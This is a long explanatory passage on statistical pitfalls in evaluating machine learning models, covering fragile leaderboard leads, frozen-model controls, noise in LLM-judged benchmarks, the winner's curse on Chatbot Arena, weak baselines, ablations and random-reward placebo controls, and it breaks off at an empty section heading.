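Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one task out of ten and loses by 1 point on each of the others. A leads by 0.3 points on average, but its effect size is about 0.07 and its win rate is 10%. Removing the one task that A wins puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is also 10%. Calling A the better model because it has the higher average would be misleading.

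Oh calls a lead fragile if it fails any of the three tests, and applied the tests to every pair among the top models on ten public leaderboards. The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% on HELM MMLU, a standardised version of the MMLU exam benchmark, to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard. Slightly more than half of all pairs were fragile. But the ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, because TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. Those five entries have the five highest rates, and counting each benchmark once brings the average down to about 50%.

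On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. This is unsurprising because the best models have nearly equal scores, but claims to the state of the art depend on these pairs. Adding subjects did not reduce fragility, since 30% of pairs among the top 20 were fragile with seven of the 57 subjects and 39% were with all 57.

A critic could object that the thresholds are too strict, especially since failing one test is enough to make a pair fragile. Oh argues that they are lenient, because earlier researchers recommended a win rate of at least 75% before claiming that one method is better. Lowering the required win rate to 50% changes little, and between 35% and 75% of pairs remain fragile. However, Oh also claims that the share of fragile pairs stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds, which the paper's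 own figures contradict.

A model may fail the diagnostics because it specialises in a few tasks and loses on most others. That is a real difference, but Oh accepts that the diagnostics cannot distinguish it from noise. Passing them does not rule out chance either. On a speech recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three diagnostics, but only 9% differed significantly on a standard statistical test. The diagnostics are most useful for deciding how to word a claim, such as writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "outperforms" when a lead is fragile.

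### A frozen model that seems to learn

Gains and losses on single problems can cancel out in an average, so some researchers count the problems that a model learns and forgets during training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. They also ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy of the model, Qwen3-8B. Since the copy was not being trained, any change in its results had to be measurement error.

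With one answer per problem at temperature zero, the frozen model appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and forget 9. In a trained model, these changes would have suggested that training destroyed more ability than it added. Batching was the main cause. When the researchers sent 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 results changed between two runs, compared with 4 when they sent one at a time. When they took 128 answers per problem and compared the share that were correct, nearly all the false changes disappeared. One problem still appeared forgotten, and none appeared learned.

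A second measure is supposed to show whether training has given a model new abilities or only made it more reliable at what it could already do. A problem counts as newly reached if the original model fails it in all 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. In its first evaluation, the frozen model failed every attempt at 25 of 60 recent AIME problems. In its second, it solved 7 of those 25, so by this measure it had gained new ability on 28% of them.

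A model can appear to gain an ability it already had if it rarely succeeds. If a model solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts on average, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 128 attempts is about 47%. The chance that both happen, making the ability look new when the model hasn't changed, is about 25%.

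The frozen model had solved each of the seven problems exactly once, so requiring two successes seemed to fix the measure. The fix looked perfect when Xu and colleagues first checked it on a single pair of evaluations. But they had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, because every training experiment began with one. When they compared all 110 ordered pairs, the stricter measure still showed new ability on 5.8% of unreached problems. One self-trained model scored 4.8%, no better than a model with no training.

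They solved this by dropping the threshold. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a rise in the success rate at least as large as the trained model's. They corrected for testing 60 problems at once. To check the method, they held out each of the 11 evaluations in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improvement in any of them.

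The real comparison included distillation, in which the model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The table counts improvements on the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Runs shown | Change in accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 | 8 to 11 |
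| Self-training on majority answers | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0 to 2 |
| Self-training on answers known to be right | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning from majority answers | 1 | +1.6 | 1 |
| None (frozen model) | 11 | none | 0 |

The control removed the false gains but not every gain. Distillation clearly helped on problems the model could rarely solve, but it is less certain that it created new ability. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, distillation improved five across its three runs and self-training improved two, which is not a significant difference. The reinforcement learning runs ended in endless repetition, so their count of improved problems may be too low.

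Some of the forgetting was real too. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model was unsure of them, the model lost 106 problems it had solved before after one self-training method and 88 after another, while the frozen model typically lost 8. The run that lost 106 still raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. All these results come from one small model after short training, and they do not show that self-training can never add new abilities.

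In the same paper, a safety test with ten prompts suggested that self-training had lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 10 points. With 50 prompts the drop disappeared, although a change smaller than about 11 points remained possible.

### Benchmarks scored by language models

Essays and advice have no answer key, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how small a difference such benchmarks can detect. Nine judges gave about 350,000 scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, to answers from dozens of systems. Most of the questions came from three popular benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

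When each judge marks each answer once, the error variance of a system's score is

σ² = σ²(system × question) / n_q + σ²(system × judge) / n_j + σ²(rest) / (n_q × n_j)

where n_q and n_j are the numbers of questions and judges. The first term is there because some systems do better on some questions, and the second because some judges favour some systems. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is 1.96 × √(2σ²). More questions shrink the first and third terms but leave the second as it was. A team with one judge cannot remove that judge's preferences by adding questions.

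The smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points at the benchmarks' usual sizes. Anand collected 60 improvements claimed in published papers on similar scales, converted them to the 0–5 scale, and found a median of 0.28. Most came from tests that the study had not measured, so the fairest comparison is with the 17 gains claimed on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17, and all 17 were below the benchmark's detectable difference of 0.54.

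Judges agreed much more when asked which of two answers was better, and one judge was enough for a reliable ranking. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, which is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this type. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but 37 of the 53 gains were still too small for the benchmarks to detect with one judge.

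A gain below the detectable difference may still be real, so these figures do not prove the papers wrong. The figures also depend on the choice of judges. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, and reliability improved on every benchmark when Anand kept only the six current models. The scoring instructions mattered less for the MT-Bench result. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the detectable difference with 30 questions only from 0.61 to 0.56, still far above the median claim.

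The calculation also treats the judge as one of many that the team could have used. If a paper claims only that one named judge prefers its system, that judge's consistent preferences are part of the claim, not noise. A smaller improvement is then enough to support the claim, but the result is less useful to anyone who wants better answers rather than higher marks from that judge.

Repeating the marking is a sensible check if the judge really marks the answers again. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

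### What a sound comparison reports

For the two models in the worked example, a sound report could read: "B scored 81.5% and A 80.0% on the same 1,000 questions, a difference of 1.5 points (95% interval −0.4 to 3.4), with one answer per question." It should also state whether the questions come in groups, how many other models the team compared, and the temperature, time limits and computing resources used. If a language model marked the answers, the report should give its name and version, the scoring instructions, and whether the team showed it the answers in both orders.

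The other information a report needs depends on its claim. Choosing between two finished models does not require knowing how another training run would have turned out. A claim that one training method is better than another requires several seeds for each method and an interval that includes the variation between seeds. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, which may be far too few for small gains, as the Greek experiments showed. A claim about learning or forgetting requires running a frozen model through the same evaluation, preferably many times. In their data, it took about nine evaluations of the untrained model to get a stable error rate, and four were too few.

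In Anand's audit of papers on judge-scored benchmarks, about a fifth stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and fewer than half reported any uncertainty. Some of the missing figures would take almost no extra work to produce. A team that has tested two models on the same questions already has the data for a paired comparison. If it publishes the results for each question, other teams can make the same comparison with later models.

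## Choosing the best of many results

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. A model that comes first among ten has probably had some luck on the test, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### How far the best score overstates

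Suppose a team makes ten variants of its arithmetic model, all equally good, with a true score of 80%. It gives each variant its own 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.26 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the team should expect a best score of

80 + 1.54 × 1.26 ≈ 81.9%

It appears to have gained 1.9 points by choosing among ten models of identical quality.

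In practice all ten variants would answer the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller. An easy set of questions raises every score together, and that doesn't help any one variant to win. Only the luck that the variants do not share can separate them. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two variants, then

expected inflation = m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where m is the expected highest draw (1.54 for ten variants) and SE is the standard error. In the earlier paired comparison of two arithmetic models, ρ was about 0.7.

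| Variants tested | Inflation with separate questions, points | Inflation with the same questions (ρ = 0.7), points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Sharing the questions does not make any single score more accurate, since an easy set still flatters the winner along with everyone else.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so the variant with the best score is probably better than average as well as lucky. Choosing it is sensible, but quoting its winning score is a mistake. A retest on new questions would give a fair figure.

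### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. A chatbot that leads another by d points is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 51% for a lead of 10.

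Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unnamed model variants on the site, saw the scores privately and released only the variant they preferred. To trace the variants, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They traced 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

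They then simulated a company that tests several variants and keeps the best. One summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from twenty. In both cases the variants had different true scores, so much of the gain came from finding a better model.

Luck alone would produce a much smaller gain. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of ten identical models would gain about 10 points and the best of fifty about 14. Singh and colleagues use a rougher formula that gives 18 points for the best of fifty.

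In March 2025 they also ran a live experiment, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. Luck can therefore move a model several places, but one pair of scores isn't enough to estimate how much companies gained in practice. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

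The site's operators disputed much of the paper. Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. In Arena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and Arena expected this gain to vanish as new votes arrived. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the paper's simulation confuses choosing a better variant with choosing a lucky one, and argued that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

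The operators are right about luck, and their figure is close to the theoretical value. But their argument doesn't show that the ranking is fair, because a company that submits 27 variants gets 27 chances to find one that voters like, while a university may submit only one, and new votes don't remove that advantage.

New votes also don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one the public gets. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's listed Llama 4 was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The score may have been accurate for that version, but Meta had released a different model for download.

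Willison also objected that Arena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants. The public would have learned from those scores how often a company's attempts failed.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 labeled a model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label remained until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The operators also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants.

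Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to require companies to publish the scores of variants they withdraw, but the policy does not do this. It also sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. The operators now also do business with the companies they rank. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's income from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses reached $100 million a year in June 2026.

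### Correcting the score of a tuned prompt

The same problem arises inside a single team. Many developers now improve a model's prompt with a program called a tuner, which writes candidate prompts, tries each on sample questions and keeps the one that scores best. The winning prompt's score is the highest of many noisy scores.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN, which starts after the tuner has finished:

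1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts, so that nobody can add or rewrite one.
2. Take a pool of questions that the tuner never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and turn the scores into weights. A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where a smaller τ puts more of the weight on the best prompts.
4. Score the prompts again on the second half, and take the average using those weights.
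5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly changing how much each question counts, 2,000 times. The calculation allows for each question's effect on the choice of prompts as well as on their scores.

The correction works because each split uses different questions to choose a prompt and to score it. Zhang and colleagues use weights instead of picking one winner because tiny changes in the data can switch the winner when two prompts are nearly tied. In their controlled tests, picking one winner reduced confidence interval coverage to 89.8%, while weighting kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

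The tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, with eleven models and two tuners. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and tuner. In only 109 of 176 cases did that score lead to the same conclusion as the reference value about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 167 for SIREN.

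These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because the reference uses SIREN's weighting rule. In the experiments, scores ran from 0 to 1 and τ was 1, so a prompt that scored 40% got only about 10% more weight than one that scored 30%. This made the reference close to a plain average of the whole shortlist. A team that deploys its single best prompt would usually do better than that average, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap comes partly from the difference in rules.

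A simpler method in the same paper estimates the inflation better. It picks the top prompt on one part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over repeated splits. The best score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average, depending on the subject and tuner. That gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, since choosing on fewer questions tends to produce a slightly worse prompt. For a team that will use one prompt, the simpler method measures the more relevant quantity.

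### Choices made after seeing the results

A team can also select among results without testing many models. If it compares one new model with one old one, using three scoring rules, four datasets and five prompts, it has 60 comparisons. The winner's curse applies if the team chooses which to report after seeing them.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows experimentally that the choice of tasks strongly affects which method looks best. This choice can skew results even when nobody intends to mislead. For example, a team that drops the datasets where its method lost may sincerely believe they were unsuitable.

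Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. If two models are equally good and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of questions, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there at least once. The same problem arises when a team saves many versions of a model during training and reports the one that did best on the test.

A team can also form its hypothesis after seeing the results. Suppose the new arithmetic model shows no overall gain, but the team checks 20 types of problem and finds a significant gain on ratios. Even if the model had improved on none of them, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The team overclaims if it reports that it set out to test ratios. It should instead report the gain as a pattern noticed afterwards, which is a useful suggestion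 for the next experiment.

One safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing or depositing a dated plan before running the experiment. The other, which protects against different problems, is a final test set that the team uses only once, after making its choices.

| Choice | What a preregistered plan fixes | What an untouched final test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | One main scoring rule | Whether the lead holds on new questions, though other scoring rules may still disagree |
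| Datasets | The full list to report | Whether the lead extends to other datasets, if the test includes them |
| Prompts | The wording, or an equal search for both models | The winning prompt's score without the luck that helped it win |
| Stopping point | The number of questions and training steps, or a rule for stopping | The chosen version's score on questions that did not influence when to stop |
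| Hypothesis | The prediction, with a date | Whether the pattern appears in data that did not suggest it |

Preregistration takes time and can commit a team to a plan that turns out to be poor. A team that discovers halfway through that its metric is faulty can change it, but should report the change and both sets of results. Preregistration is also harder to enforce in machine learning than in medicine, because a team can often run an experiment overnight, see the outcome and register the plan the next morning without anyone outside knowing.

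A final test needs its own questions, which leaves fewer for development. If a team with 2,000 questions sets half aside, the standard errors during development grow by about 41%. A team that changes its model after a disappointing final score also needs a new set of questions for the final test.

Competition organisers can impose both safeguards from outside by setting the rules in advance and keeping the final answers secret. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues for this reason that the field should give competition results more weight.

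### Whether a whole field overfits its tests

Researchers use public benchmarks repeatedly, despite the rule that a test should be used only once. Thousands of researchers may try ideas on the same questions for years, each building on whatever scored well before. In theory, this can inflate scores much more than choosing the best from a list of methods fixed in advance.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing submits 400 sets of random answers. The best set will probably score about 55%. The person can then use the scores to build a better entry by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below half and taking a majority vote across all 400. This combined entry will score about 69%, although it would still get only 50% on new questions.

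*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes the general result. When researchers fix their models beforehand, the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But if each choice depends on earlier scores, no efficient method can guarantee even mildly valid results for more than about n² requests to a test of n questions, under standard assumptions about what computers can do. A leaderboard can limit the error by revealing less. The Ladder algorithm shows a new score only if an entry clearly beats that participant's previous best, so most of the random entries above would get no new score.

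Researchers do not usually behave like that attacker, so the danger needs testing on real benchmarks. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly check their models against a public ranking, and a separate test, used only once, decides the final ranking. They compared the public and final results and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

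In the same year, Recht and colleagues produced what Stanford AIMS Lab considers the cleanest evidence. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

A one-point gain on the old test generally meant a gain of more than one point on the new one. If overfitting had caused the drop, we would expect newer models to have lost the most, since researchers had developed them after years of feedback from the old tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. A model's score on the old ImageNet test therefore overstated how well it would do on new photographs, although comparisons between models were mostly sound.

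### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a general defence of benchmarks on findings like these. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he sets out and accepts critics' complaints about overfitting and gaming. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers put test sets on the internet, against statistical advice to lock them away, and the field progressed anyway.

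His explanation, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, and its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's. The strongest evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

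This fits the arithmetic of comparing models on the same questions. A harder test lowers every model's score, but their ranking stays the same if the scores fall by similar amounts. The result also limits the claims a benchmark can support. In the arithmetic example, a model may still be better than last year's on new problems even if it no longer gets 87% of them correct.

Hardt himself describes three ways the defence fails for language models. The first is that language models are trained on different collections of text, whereas the ImageNet models all had the same training data, so one language model may have trained far more than another on the kind of task in the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they aim to measure similar skills. It proposes training every model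 on the same examples of the task before testing it. This makes the comparison of the underlying models fairer, but someone choosing a chatbot to use today may care more about how it performs without that extra training.

Benchmarks that combine many tasks have a different weakness, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place across three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models are added that finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average place becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed.

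The last problem is that language models used as judges favour their own answers. Statistical corrections for this need some human marks. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Selection can also distort a ranking directly, as it did on Chatbot Arena. Even a stable ranking is fair only if all competitors had a similar number of attempts.

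## Weak baselines, ablations and placebo controls

A team often tunes its own method far more than the baseline. Suppose last year's arithmetic model scores 82% with its published settings and 85% with the best of 50 settings. The new model scores 82% with the first settings the team tries and 85.5% after the same search. If the team tunes only its own model, it reports a gain of 3.5 points, whereas equal tuning would reduce the gain to 0.5 points.

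When researchers tune a new method but not the baseline, the tuned model really is better than the untuned one and will probably stay better on new questions. A retest can show that a model won by luck, but it can't show whether the gain came mostly from tuning rather than from the new method. The only way to find out is to tune the baseline as well.

Tuning is one of several things that a fair comparison has to equalise.

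| What to equalise | How a difference can flatter the new method |
|---|---|
| Tuning budget | The team tries 50 settings for its own model and one for the baseline |
| Computing power | The new model answers each problem ten times and takes a vote, while the baseline answers once |
| Data | Only the new model trains on extra worked solutions |
| Prompts | The team words the prompt to suit the new model |
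| Evaluation code | The scoring program accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", and the baseline writes fractions |

The program used to mark answers can matter a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit of widely used programs for marking mathematics, in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the correct one.

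Equal tuning can also be hard to define. If a team tries fifty settings of each method, and one run of the new method costs a hundred times as much as one run of the baseline, the money spent on the new method would pay for 5,000 settings of the baseline. The team can deal with this by reporting each method's cost along with its score.

### How often baselines are weak

In an early systematic count from physics, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations such as those for the flow of liquids and gases. Of these, 76 reported beating a standard numerical method, but McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

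The most common fault was to compare speeds at different levels of accuracy. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Suppose a solver needs 1,000 seconds on a fine grid, and a model trained on its output needs 2 seconds but makes errors of 3%. The model looks 500 times faster, but the same solver might reach 3% error on a coarse grid in 1 second, which would make it twice as fast as the model. McGreivy and Hakim point out that if accuracy is allowed to differ, a method can be orders of magnitude faster than itself. They therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against a method that is efficient for the problem.

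They also re-ran ten of the results with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine learning model. They mostly picked highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The count of 60 depends on their judgement of what makes a baseline efficient, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

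Graph machine learning makes predictions about items in a network, such as the topic of a scientific paper based on its text and citations. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it already had in somebody else's paper. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published figure would have at least halved the method's distance from the state of the art. For example, this would happen if a paper reported 80% for a baseline that had already scored 84% in another paper, and the record was 88%.

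The 67.1% probably overstates how often researchers neglect their baselines. A paper with dozens of results counts towards it if even one figure is low, and Ritzert made no correction for testing so many. The winner's curse also inflates the best earlier figure, and automatic extraction can mix results from set-ups that aren't comparable. The rate for individual results is much lower, reaching 29.6% on the worst dataset. Rates were also lower for a group of datasets with a public, manually maintained leaderboard, perhaps because authors could easily look up what a baseline should score.

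A weak baseline doesn't prove that the new method is no better, so someone has to run the baselines properly. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, did this for three studies that apply large language models to graphs. The most successful low-compute baseline predicts each item's label from its word frequencies, then adjusts the prediction using the known labels of linked items. Podstawski ran 50 trials to find good settings for it and chose among them using only validation data.

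This baseline came within 3 points of the best language-model result, or beat it, on 15 of 24 tasks, so many of the gains were small for such resource-intensive methods. The language models were still significantly ahead on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and significantly behind on one. They led by almost 11 points on posts from Reddit.

Podstawski also found other faults in baselines by reading the code that researchers had released. One program mismatched the texts of scientific papers and their topics because it read them from two files that listed the papers in different orders. When Podstawski rebuilt this step, a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 29.1%, slightly worse than always guessing the most common topic. With the texts and topics matched correctly, it scored 80.9%. The researchers who released the program had reported about 29% for models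 that used only text, and had concluded that the links between papers were enough to solve the task. Podstawski could not establish whether the faulty code had produced their published figures. A baseline that does no better than always guessing the most common topic should prompt a team to look for a bug, but researchers whose own method uses the links may welcome the result instead.

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves work, but the score may come from a different set-up, and this can go unnoticed. In one paper, all 32 baseline figures in a table matched those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that the authors had copied them. The later paper reported 94.2% for one method, while another paper reported 81.8% for it on the same test questions, perhaps because the inputs or settings differed.

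Building a good baseline takes time, so Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had a language model do it. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a new deep learning method. Claude Opus 5 wrote one script per attempt, which had 30 minutes to run on ordinary processors, without any pretrained model. They measured the strength of the resulting baseline as

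strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always guessing the commonest answer. If guessing gets 25% in the arithmetic test, the deep learning model 87% and the baseline 84%, the strength is 59/62, or about 95%.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and the baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of them. The baseline recovered less than half of the gap on six tasks. All six used raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates, though the baselines did well on some other tasks of this kind.

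The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural network library. For most tasks, the instructions also gave the language model the published score to beat, although it could not see the test answers. Some reconstructed tasks differed slightly from the originals, which makes a narrow win or loss uncertain. These caveats matter little to a reviewer who only wants to know whether half an hour of computing would have come close to the published score.

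### Removing one part at a time

A strong baseline shows whether a new system is worth having. It doesn't show which part of the system deserves the credit, which is the purpose of an ablation. For a part that affects training, a careful ablation has four steps:

1. Remove one part and leave the rest of the system as it was.
2. Retune the reduced system with the same budget as the full one. The old settings suited the full system, so without this step the removal looks more harmful than it is.
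3. Train both versions with several seeds.
4. Compare them on the same questions and report the difference with its interval.

Even a careful ablation can mislead when parts affect each other. The table gives invented scores for three versions of the arithmetic system, each with two added parts.

| Added parts | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Loss from removing the first | Loss from removing the second |
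|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator; doing every sum twice | 80 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator; lessons in using it | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Calculator; clearer prompt | 80 | 83 | 82 | 85 | 3 | 2 |

The calculator and the repeated sums catch the same mistakes. Removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so each looks useless, but a team that removed both for this reason would lose 5 points. The calculator and the lessons work only together, so removing either one loses the full 5 points they contribute. A reader who added up the two losses would wrongly credit them with 10 points. The losses add up to the true gain only with the clearer prompt.

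The missing information is in the columns for "neither" and for each part alone. With all four scores, a team can calculate the interaction:

I = S(both) − S(first only) − S(second only) + S(neither)

This gives −5 for the redundant parts, +5 for the parts that depend on each other and 0 for the independent ones. It combines four noisy scores where a simple ablation combines two, so it needs twice as many seeds per version for the same precision.

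Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, since ten parts make 1,024 versions. Removing each part from the full system and adding each part to the bare one takes only 22, including the full and bare systems themselves. If a part helps when added but removing it does no harm, another part can probably substitute for it. A part probably depends on another if removing it greatly reduces performance but adding it to the bare system doesn't help.

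Ellington and colleagues ran ablations on what their language model could read, using nine tasks. The median strength of the baselines was 0.88 with the text of the original study and all its data, and about 0.82 without the text. Without any training data, it fell to 0.17. The data may supply much of the same information as the text, so the small drop from removing the text doesn't show that the text contains little of use.

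Removing a part of a model can also remove something unrelated to the idea behind that part. If the part contained a tenth of the model's parameters, the reduced model is smaller, and a smaller model may score worse whatever the part did. The team can separate the two effects by replacing the part with one of the same size that cannot do its job. If a researcher disables a part of a trained network without retraining it, the other parts have had no chance to adapt, so the result doesn't measure how well a network trained without that part would perform.

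### Random rewards as a placebo

In a drug trial, some patients take a pill without the active ingredient, so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effects of taking part. The best-known placebo in machine learning comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For mathematics, the model writes several responses to a problem and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used procedure called GRPO then compares each response with the others in its group:

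A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In the placebo version, a coin toss decided each reward and everything else stayed the same.

Gupta and Joshi describe a theory in which the speed of learning depends on J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused). Rewarding answers by coin toss makes both shares 0.5, so J is zero and the model should drift in no consistent direction. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with coin-toss rewards, improved greatly from its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table shows the change after 300 training steps.

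| What earned a reward | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The commonest of the model's own 64 answers | +27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | +26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

When every response got a reward of zero, the model did not change, as the formula implies. The effect therefore required training on unequal rewards, but those rewards did not have to be related to the right answer.

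The effect of random rewards also depended on the model. Random rewards barely changed the performance of Llama and OLMo models or made it worse, and the OLMo models improved clearly only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues then tried two recently published training methods that use very little information about the right answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced about three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. Whatever the explanation, a team that tested a new reward on this model alone and gained 20 points would have no evidence that the reward had taught the model anything. The team would need to show a larger gain than random rewards produce, preferably on several families of model.

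Correct rewards added the remaining 7.7 points beyond the effect of random ones. This difference may understate what correct rewards can teach, because the two kinds of training may partly substitute for each other. On OLMo, where random rewards did nothing, correct rewards still helped. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also changed its way of working over time, which suggests that it was learning something the other rewards did not teach.

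Other researchers have since used this placebo control. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that gives a model messages about its reward while it works on a problem. Qwen2.5-7B performed better with real messages than with misleading ones, but it also performed better with misleading messages than with none. Without the misleading messages as a placebo, the whole gain would have seemed to come from accurate feedback.

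### A starting score that was too low

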